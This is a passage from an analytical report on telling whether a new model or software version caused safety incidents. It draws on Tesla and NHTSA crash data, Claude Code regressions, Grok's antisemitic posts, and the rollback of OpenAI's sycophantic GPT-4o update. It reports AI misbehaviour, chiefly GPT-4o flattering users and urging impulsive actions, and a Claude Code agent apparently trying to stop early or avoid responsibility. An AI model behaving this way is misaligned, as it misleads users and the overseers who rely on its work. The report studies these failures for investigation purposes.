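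There may have been a real change in the cars too. Tesla's data showed some behaviour that coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the case closed. The updates may well have worked, but publicity had also faded and owners may have stopped reporting incidents. NHTSA gave no mileage for these years, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

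### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required certain manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes in which driving software was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers two kinds of software. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi.

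NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data collected under the order before June 2025, lists separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions, the last two added in 2023. Companies could claim that any of the three was confidential, and the public file then showed a redaction notice. The notice did not mean that NHTSA had accepted the claim.

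Under the rules in force since June 2025, companies can still request confidentiality for three of the published fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. An outsider may therefore learn the make, model and model year of a car that crashed but not which version of the automation software it was using. In September 2026, for example, a Tesla filing showed that driver assistance had been on when a Model Y left a Missouri interstate and its driver died, but the filing was redacted, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*.

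In May 2026, Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, objected to these redactions. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepted that some technical specifications might deserve protection but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA kept the rules unchanged. It replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked confidential.

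NHTSA also publishes the month and year of a crash, but not the day. If an update reaches cars on the 15th and the version is redacted, an outsider cannot tell whether a crash that month happened before or after the update.

The date a company files a crash report does not reliably show which software was involved. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit into possible delays in Tesla's crash reports, some of which had arrived in a single batch. Tesla attributed the timing to a data collection fault that it said it had fixed. Anyone counting crashes by filing date would have seen a jump in the month the batch arrived and might have blamed the newest software.

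The records lack exposure data: companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. The older form included the odometer reading of the car that crashed, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven by all the cars that didn't crash. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year, which allows for growth in the number of cars with the technology. The yearly count could therefore rise even if the software stayed equally safe per mile.

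When NHTSA renewed the order in 2026, it declined to add fleet mileage to the reporting requirements. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can still request mileage when investigating a particular product. This choice is defensible for a regulator deciding whether to open an investigation, since a single alarming crash may be reason enough, but it means that others can't calculate crash rates per mile from the order's data alone.

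The number of reports also depends on which crashes companies find out about, because a manufacturer has to report a crash only after learning of it. Some cars transmit far more crash data than others. Consumer Reports cites an official investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted the company. If a software update improved a car's ability to detect and transmit crashes, the number of reports would rise even if the number of crashes did not.

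Changes to reporting rules also cause breaks in the data. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes of automated vehicles, mostly those in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage was unlikely to exceed $1,000. A robotaxi company that released new software that month would have had fewer crashes to report under the new version, even if it crashed just as often. NHTSA kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it could make comparisons with earlier reports difficult.

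### The Autosteer finding

The best-known attempt to compare crash rates before and after a change in driving software was part of NHTSA's investigation of a fatal Tesla crash. In May 2016, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance engaged drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, it compared the rates of crashes in which an airbag deployed before and after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, using data from Tesla on 43,781 cars.

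Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report* says NHTSA calculated rates of 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles before Autosteer and 0.8 after it, a drop of almost 40%. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicised the figure the day it appeared, and Tesla cited it again in March 2018 after another driver died with Autopilot engaged.

In May 2018, NHTSA distanced itself from that use of its work, telling reporters that it had made only a "cursory comparison" and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). It had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have been a reason to investigate further. The calculation also covered all miles driven after installation, whether or not the driver had switched Autosteer on.

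By then a small Maryland data firm, Quality Control Systems Corp., was suing for the underlying data. NHTSA had refused to release the data, saying that disclosure would likely cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the government, its lawyers handed over the data in November 2018, 641 days after the firm's first request. The firm published its reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the following February.

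To divide a car's miles into those before and after Autosteer was installed, an analyst needs the odometer reading at installation. NHTSA had requested that figure, but Tesla apparently supplied two others, the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. The reading at installation was therefore known only for the 5,714 cars in which the two were identical. For the rest, the two readings differed or at least one was missing.

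| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Deployments before | Million miles counted before | Deployments after | Million miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the one after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
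| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The 14,260 cars in the third row had driven some distance before they got Autosteer, but nobody knew how far. NHTSA counted their 15 earlier airbag deployments but none of their earlier miles, which pushed up the "before" rate. For the cars in the second row, NHTSA excluded the miles driven between the two odometer readings from both periods, because they belonged partly to each. Those miles came to about 2.6 times the "before" mileage it counted for those cars. The last group has negative mileage because some cars had no final odometer reading, and NHTSA subtracted their earlier reading from zero.

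Among the 5,714 cars with exact readings, the rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. The interval formula for a rate ratio puts the increase between 4% and 143%. For NHTSA's totals, the same formula gives a decrease of between 21% and 52%. The two results conflict, even though both intervals exclude "no effect". Neither interval accounts for miles missing from the data.

NHTSA's 39% drop depends heavily on how one treats missing mileage. Keeping only the cars in the first two rows, which had mileage counted for both periods, shrinks the drop to about 11%. Keeping every car but assigning the second row's uncounted miles to the period before Autosteer turns the drop into a rise of about 17%. This second figure is an extreme case, because some of those miles certainly came after installation. But the calculation still includes no "before" miles for the third row, and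 adding them would lower the "before" rate further.

The 59% increase isn't a reliable estimate of Autosteer's effect either. It comes from 13% of the cars, and nobody has explained why only those cars had exact readings. Quality Control Systems said that it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. In its regression model, the odds of an airbag deployment were about 2.4 times higher after installation, but, oddly, cars that had driven further were less likely to have had one. The data may be wrong, or cars in serious crashes may accumulate fewer miles because they spend time off the road.

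Even with perfect mileage data, a fall in crashes could have come from features other than Autosteer, because some of the earlier driving also took place before Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking and forward collision warnings. NHTSA had requested data only on cars with the Autopilot package. Quality Control Systems pointed out that the same models without the package would have made a natural comparison group. The firm also doubted that Tesla knew of every airbag crash, since a car wrecked at high speed in a remote area might not be able to transmit data.

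NHTSA told reporters that it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate". According to Insurance Journal (2019), Tesla replied that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by then. This was a fair point about the age of the data, but it didn't address the missing mileage. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, thought that an overworked agency had done a back-of-the-envelope calculation that took on more importance than anyone intended.

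### Two later software remedies

Manufacturers can now carry out many US recalls by sending new software to the cars. NHTSA sometimes opens an investigation, called a recall query, into whether such a remedy worked. It has done so for a Tesla remedy from 2023 and a Waymo remedy from 2025.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot, about 2.03 million cars. It acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Teslarati reported that Tesla delivered the remedy in software version 2023.44.30, which added controls and alerts reminding drivers to use the system properly.

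NHTSA (2024) opened a recall query on 25 April 2024 after 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. The agency had also tested the cars with the camera obscured and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). It is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed the query.

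The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of the kind it was meant to address. To tell whether such crashes became rarer, NHTSA would need the number of similar crashes under the old software and the miles driven with each version. The 13 earlier crashes can't serve as the comparison, because that count includes only fatal crashes and covers a different length of time.

A better comparison may have been possible, because the cars did not all update at once. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 cars, or 90%, as of the 1 May 2024 report, and 98.8% by January 2026. For some months, cars with the old and new software were on the same roads in the same weather. An analyst who knew each car's software version and mileage could have compared the two groups' crash rates week by week, although the cars that updated first may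 not have been typical.

The version number alone would not have shown whether the remedy reduced crashes. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it, so two cars with identical software could have behaved differently. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns, and these might have accounted for some of any fall in crashes.

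Waymo's driverless taxis broke the rules around school buses, and the company completed a software remedy in November 2025. On 10 November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and that most of the incidents had happened after the remedy was complete.

Violations continued after the remedy, but they may have become less frequent. Suppose the taxis met 10,000 stopped school buses before the remedy and illegally passed 20, then met 40,000 afterwards and illegally passed 30. Sixty per cent of the violations would have come after the remedy, but the rate would have fallen from 2 to 0.75 per 1,000 buses. If the taxis had met the same number of buses in both periods, the same counts would mean that the rate had risen by 50 per cent.

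The number of stopped school buses the taxis encountered would be a much better measure of exposure than miles driven, and the vehicles' sensor records might allow Waymo to estimate it. Miles driven would be a poor measure because a taxi can cover thousands of miles during the summer holidays without meeting a school bus, so a remedy released in June might appear to work perfectly until September.

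### What a vehicle's version number covers

None of these cases isolates the effect of a trained model. The Autopilot recall largely concerned alerts and controls, which are part of the deployment. If misuse crashes had clearly fallen afterwards, that would have been evidence that the old alerts and controls were part of the cause, but it would have been little evidence about the network that interprets the camera images. In the phantom-braking case, Tesla removed a sensor, so the software had to work from different information. Autosteer was a new feature, and using it changed what both the driver and the car were doing.

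A car's software version labels a whole package. Comparing two versions can show that a release made driving safer or more dangerous, but to attribute the difference to a trained model, an investigator also needs to know what else was in the release. Vehicles have more parts that can change than chatbots do, including sensors and physical controls.

### The smallest record that would do

The minimum for a version comparison is surprisingly small. For each version and each week, a company would have to record the exposure and the number of incidents that met a fixed definition. This invented example covers three weeks in which version B replaces version A:

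| Week | Version | Million miles | Airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | A | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 7 |

Version A had 20 crashes in 17 million miles and version B had 10 in 13 million, so B's crash rate was 0.65 times A's. The interval for this ratio runs from 0.31 to 1.40, so three weeks of data are not enough to tell whether B is safer. An analyst can add more weeks to the table and, because both versions appear in week 2, can compare them under the same traffic and weather. For a chatbot, the analyst would count conversations instead of miles.

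To produce the table, the company needs the date each incident happened, the exact version running at the time, and any settings that alter its behaviour. It must also assign exposure to exact versions, based on when each car or server actually switched. It should note any change in how it finds incidents. To tell whether the model made a release worse, investigators also need a record of which parts of the product changed in each version.

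Incident records can distinguish software versions without revealing confidential names. To compare versions, outsiders need to know which incidents involved the same version, but not what it is called. NHTSA already does this with vehicle identification numbers. It withholds the last six characters and publishes its own code that shows when two reports concern the same car. A similar code for software versions would hide their names and still allow comparison, provided that companies used the same codes when they reported mileage.

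## What else changes when the model changes

Chatbot releases, like car software releases, bundle changes together, and a new model often makes some of the other changes necessary. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each model behaves slightly differently, so the company tunes its product before every release. Other changes coincide by accident. TianPan.co's engineering blog post *The Rollout Sequencing Problem* describes separate teams launching a new model, a longer context limit and a new server setting together because they share a release day.

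### Settings and rules around the model

Changes to the *system prompt* are the easiest for outsiders to see at Anthropic, which publishes the prompts for its chat apps. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompts of two successive models. The prompt released with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 had a much longer section on child safety and, for the first time, told Claude not to give specific diet or exercise numbers to users who show signs of disordered eating. If harmful diet advice became rarer after that date, an investigator might credit the new weights for an improvement that the new instruction caused. The instruction might also hide the problem if the new weights were worse on this subject.

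Companies also remove instructions from system prompts. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. To discourage dependency, the old prompt told Claude not to thank users for reaching out or invite them to keep talking. The new prompt dropped those instructions. If more users became unhealthily attached to Fable 5.1, their removal would be as plausible a cause as the new model.

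*Reasoning effort* controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. By late April 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, defaulted to "xhigh" effort for Opus 4.7 and "high" for every other model. Comparing Opus 4.7 with another model at the default settings therefore also meant comparing two effort levels. The extra effort could make Opus 4.7 look more careful than its new weights alone would make it, or hide that those weights had made it more careless.

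*Memory handling* determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. If the product drops a user's warning not to touch a certain file, the model may overwrite the file and look reckless. Better memory can compensate for a model that has become worse at following instructions. Stored memories can also amplify a model's faults. In 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory feature could worsen GPT-4o's flattery.

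The harm a model can do depends partly on its *tools*. The Opus 4.7 prompt includes an instruction to try tools before asking the user for missing information, which gives Claude more chances to take a wrong action. Tools can also hide an improvement in the model. Users reported on Reddit that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a smaller model, and that only detailed logs show this, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). If Haiku makes the mistakes, improving Opus will do little to prevent them.

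A stricter filter can make a worse model look safer by blocking harmful answers before users see them. A looser filter lets through harmful answers that the old model may have produced just as often. The company can check for both effects by counting the harmful answers its filter blocked along with those that reached users.

A *usage policy* affects both what people do and what reviewers count as an incident. Fable 5.1's prompt forbids reproducing song lyrics in any amount. If reviewers adopted the same standard, they would start recording short quotations they had previously ignored, and the new model would seem to breach copyright more often. If a company banned its riskiest users at launch, incidents would fall for a reason unrelated to the model's weights.

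Prices matter for a similar reason. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had moved business customers toward usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple costs for heavy users. If those users cut back, the remaining conversations may be more or less risky. Even if none of this changes, faults in the serving software can make an unchanged model perform worse, as they did at Anthropic in 2025.

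### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
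| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared to freeze. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium.

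The bug came from an attempt to speed up old sessions. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

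The third change was an instruction meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no problem in weeks of internal tests and released the instruction on the same day as the model.

A before-and-after study of that release would probably have blamed Opus 4.7. Anthropic had fixed the bug on 10 April, so the days just before the launch were free of all three problems, while the days just after it had both a new model and a harmful instruction. If the baseline had started in early March, the two earlier problems would have lowered the old model's average, and the study might have mistaken Opus 4.7 for an improvement.

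To find the cause, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower on one of the evaluations. Because the old model did worse too, the new weights can't explain that drop. Anthropic gave no margin of error, though, and one evaluation out of a broad set may show a small drop by chance. Anthropic also said the instruction caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, which makes the effect of any single line harder to measure.

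Anthropic said that its API, through which developers send requests directly to a model, was not affected. API customers are a useful comparison group because they used the same weights without Claude Code's system prompt, default effort or faulty memory handling. If the weights had deteriorated, their results should have worsened too.

API customers who moved to Opus 4.7 got the new model without the brevity instruction. Subtracting their change in quality from Claude Code's would remove the model's effect and leave the product's. The second chatbot in the earlier invented example had the opposite role, because it kept the old model.

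The comparison has weaknesses. API customers write their own prompts and choose when to switch models, and outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claim that the API was working properly. Some developers may also have been in the wrong group without knowing it, because the faults affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents.

### What one heavy user's logs showed

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, who works on AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a detailed complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ben Vanik analyzed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). The full version, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April.

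The most useful measure was the number of files Claude read per edit. It was 6.6 until 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. Claude was increasingly changing code without reading the surrounding code.

InfoQ thought the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match less well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change on Anthropic's list. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying as bcherny, named a February change that might explain the early decline. Opus 4.6 had launched with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think. Because the new weights arrived together with this feature, the logs can't be used to separate their effects, and the new weights may have contributed to the February decline.

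The analysis attributed the problem to a different change. In early March, Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users, and the share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% by 12 March. Cherny replied that this affected only the display. The reduction in default effort came a day or so before the hiding began, so the analysis may have attributed the problem to the more visible of the two changes.

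There are other reasons for caution. Claude wrote the analysis, the logs come from a single software effort, and in early March the user went from running at most three sessions at once to running between five and ten or more. A script that detected Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This difference is probably an artefact, because the user had apparently built the script in response to the problem, so it could not have recorded earlier cases.

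### Grok without a new model

When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, outsiders suspected a new model, but by xAI's account there was none. Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly". The computer scientist Talia Ringer thought the posts probably came from a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which was due on 9 July. She expected that a fix would require retraining, according to an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

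xAI's own statement, which afaqs (2025) quotes, instead blamed the update that restored the outdated instructions, which it located "upstream of the @grok bot". Engadget reproduces the technical part. Like Anthropic, xAI had experimented with the wording of the instructions to find which lines were responsible, and it named three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply "just like a human". xAI concluded that these lines made Grok echo extremist views that users had already expressed in a thread.

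Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified", and Engadget notes that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting. Daily Dot reported that users found strange posts going back to 5 July, two days before the faulty update. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites an observer who pointed out that Grok had already used one of the offending phrases hundreds of times. The update cannot have caused the earlier posts. They might have come from the instruction that xAI published over the holiday weekend, from the model, or from both. xAI's experiments may explain the surge on 8 July but not all the earlier posts.

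On 8 July, xAI said it had begun to block hate speech before Grok could post it, and late the next day it released Grok 4. A before-and-after study of the aftermath could also mislead, by attributing a drop in hateful posts to the new model when the block had caused it.

### How users respond to a new model

People also change what they ask. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that measured this with 1,893 participants. Each participant had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an OpenAI image generator. Participants were randomly assigned either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 and did not know which one they had.

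The researchers scored how closely each image resembled its target. They then ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows the gain in similarity over a baseline of DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

The total gain was 0.0164, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Running the old prompts on the new model produced 0.0084 of it, about half. The rest came from the prompts people wrote after seeing what DALL-E 3 could do. Those prompts were 24% longer on average.

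That split depends on the order of the comparison. On DALL-E 2, the new prompts produced a gain of just 0.0020, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the prompts change first and the model second, the model accounts for the remaining 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both calculations are correct, because the new prompts helped only when used with the better model.

Incident investigators have to decide what to count as the model's effect. Users' adaptation differs from a new filter because users adapt in response to the model. If the company had kept the old model, they would have kept writing the old prompts. The full effect of the version change therefore includes adaptation, but a test that runs old conversations on the new model leaves it out. Suppose users discover that a new model can handle long, detailed requests, and some begin to ask it for detailed plans to harass people. The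 old conversations would contain few such requests, so the test could make the new model look safer than it proved in use.

A third group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts. This deployment step erased 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2, partly because GPT-4 added details that the user had not wanted.

People may also be slow to adapt to a new model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors are now in its predictions about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions after the update.

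One experiment used a game to test how updating an AI affects the people who work with it. Workers sorted objects with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. They could accept its answer or work out the correct one themselves for no gain or loss. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so workers could expect to profit only by learning where Marvin went wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced no new errors, the teams of workers and Marvin did better. When it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, they did worse than teams that had received no update, because the workers had to learn again when to trust it.

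Such an update could raise the number of incidents even though the model makes fewer mistakes overall. The rise should shrink as users learn the new pattern, so an investigator should look at several weeks of data before estimating a lasting effect. Even a temporary rise is an effect of the version change, and it may be serious if the early mistakes involve patients.

### New users and new attention

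A launch attracts people who have not used the product before. Dividing incidents by conversations corrects for the extra use but not for differences between old and new users. In the earlier invented example, the main chatbot's rate rose from 20 to 36 incidents per million conversations. Suppose existing users still held 2.0 million conversations and had 40 incidents, while newcomers testing the new model's limits held the other 0.5 million and had 50 incidents. The total would be the same 90 incidents in 2.5 million conversations, but the rate among existing users would have stayed at 20 per million.

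Limiting the comparison to people who had accounts before the launch excludes newcomers, but it still misses those who left. Fortune reported that several dissatisfied Claude Code users had cancelled their subscriptions. If the people a new version harms most are the first to leave, the rate among the remaining users will understate the damage.

Publicity can distort the count too, as it may have done with the complaints about Tesla's braking. Once Grok's posts attracted attention, people looked for more and shared older examples alongside new ones. An investigator who dated each example by when it was shared would have placed some of the earlier posts after the 7 July update. Dating incidents by when they happened avoids that error, although recent incidents will still be easier to find than old ones.

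### Separating the causes

The first step is to list everything that changed. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) gives dated notes for each version of Claude Code, including releases on 17 and 18 April, within two days of the Opus 4.7 launch. Willison's public archive of the chat apps' system prompts highlights what changed between versions. Some of those prompts changed while the model stayed the same, as Haiku 4.5's did on 18 January 2026. Comparing incidents before and after such a date can show the effect of the new prompt alone.

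No public log is complete. Willison notes that Anthropic does not publish the system prompts for Claude Code, and that its published chat prompts omit tool descriptions. Dates can be unreliable too. Cherny dated the effort change to 3 March, but Anthropic's later account dated it to 4 March. InfoQ mentions a user who still found the brevity instruction in the prompt after Anthropic announced its removal.

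Once investigators have the list, they can undo one change at a time. But this can mislead when two changes interact, as in these invented results for a new model and a new prompt:

| Harmful answers per 1,000 test conversations | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 12 |
| New model | 11 | 30 |

Restoring the old model cuts the rate from 30 to 12, and restoring the old prompt cuts it from 30 to 11. Each step removes nearly all of the increase, so a company that tried only one would probably blame whichever change it had undone. With all four results, it can see that neither change does much harm alone, though the model and the prompt are both still causes in that deployment.

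After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised to test every change to that product's system prompt on each model and to release risky changes gradually. It also told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they were meant for. That restriction protects people on older models but makes live data harder to interpret. In April, users of Opus 4.6 also received the brevity instruction, so a comparison was possible. If only the new model's users receive an instruction, only a test can separate its effect from the model's.

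Unaffected products such as the API are one comparison group, and the affected product may contain others. The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic could compare idle and continuous sessions on the same model in the same week. A deterioration in the weights should appear in both groups, while the bug should appear only in the idle sessions.

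Investigators can also look at an outcome that the model could not have affected, which epidemiologists call a negative control. For a chatbot, billing complaints might work. If they rise from 200 in 2.0 million conversations before the launch to 375 in 2.5 million afterwards, the rate ratio is 1.5. A new model has no obvious way to cause billing errors, so the rise suggests that users have become more willing to complain. Dividing the incident ratio of 1.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.81. This correction works only if publicity affects both kinds of complaint equally, and it would fail if the company had changed its prices that week.

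Late reports of old incidents may be a better control, because they concern the same kind of harm. Suppose a company usually receives 10 reports a month about incidents more than a month old, and receives 30 in the first month after a launch. All 30 incidents happened before the new model was in use. If reports of recent incidents have also tripled, publicity alone could explain the increase.

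## Rolling a model back

If a new model is causing incidents, they should become less frequent after the company returns to the old one. An upgrade alone can't test that prediction. If incidents do fall after a rollback, a steady trend or a growing user base becomes a less likely explanation, as in the hypothetical chatbot example.

The weakness is that companies usually roll back when complaints peak, and peaks tend to subside by themselves, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Suppose a chatbot averages 5 incidents a week whichever model it uses, and the company rolls back after any week with 10 or more. Chance alone would produce such a week about 3% of the time, which gives about an 81% chance of at least one in a year. The weeks that set off a rollback would average 10.7 incidents, and the weeks after it would average 5. The rollback would seem to have cut incidents by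 more than half, although the model made no difference.

Investigators can reduce this bias by judging the rollback on a measure that wasn't used in deciding to roll back. If complaints prompted the rollback, they can score a random sample of conversations from before and after it. Complaints also fade for reasons other than chance. People seldom post the same screenshot twice, and a promise to fix the problem removes much of the reason to complain.

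OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record one rollback prompted by automated monitoring rather than complaints. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier, because the monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. An automated count can still rise by chance, but publicity cannot easily inflate it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's responses. If it made them longer, flags per response may have risen simply because each response contained more text to flag. The notes don't include counts, so outsiders can't check this.

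### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the source for most of the dates below, acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) is the source for the difference between free and paying users.

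| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
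| Tuesday 29 April | Had moved all free users back overnight, with paying users to follow later that day |

The new prompt came first, so any fall in complaints after Sunday night could have come from the prompt, the model or both. These invented figures show what an investigator would need to tell them apart:

| Period | Model | System prompt | Responses with unearned praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | March version | old | 10% |
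| The weekend | April version | old | 25% |
| Monday, before the rollback | April version | new | 15% |
| After the rollback | March version | new | 8% |

Anyone who compared the weekend with the days after the rollback would credit the old model with a 17-percentage-point fall, although the new prompt had already produced 10 points of it. The April version would still have caused the whole 15-point rise at the launch, because the prompt didn't change then. A new instruction can suppress a fault in the weights even if the instruction it replaced was harmless.

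Early explanations of the real case confused the two. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin said that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an "antidote". Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts and found that the new one replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had changed the weights as well as the prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that prompting can't easily undo flattery that a model has learned in training. If he was right, the patch may have removed only part of the problem.

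OpenAI could separate the effects of the two remedies by scoring a random sample of responses from each period, if its logs record which weights and prompt produced each response. Public complaints are too slow for this, because the new prompt and the new weights were in use together for only about a day. The staggered rollback offers another comparison, because for some hours on Tuesday free users had the March version while some paying users still had the April one. If flattery fell first among free users, the prompt could not explain the difference, unless OpenAI had also changed it for only one group. OpenAI has not published such an analysis. It also did not say in its post-mortem when it removed the temporary prompt, so the last row of the table may be wrong.

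The rollback did not restore a neutral model either. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that staff used the name HH for the April version and GG for the late-March version that replaced it in the rollback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The rollback therefore tested how much worse HH was than GG. If some harm continued afterwards, that would not rule out GPT-4o as a cause, because GG may have caused it too.

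### Ingredients of the update

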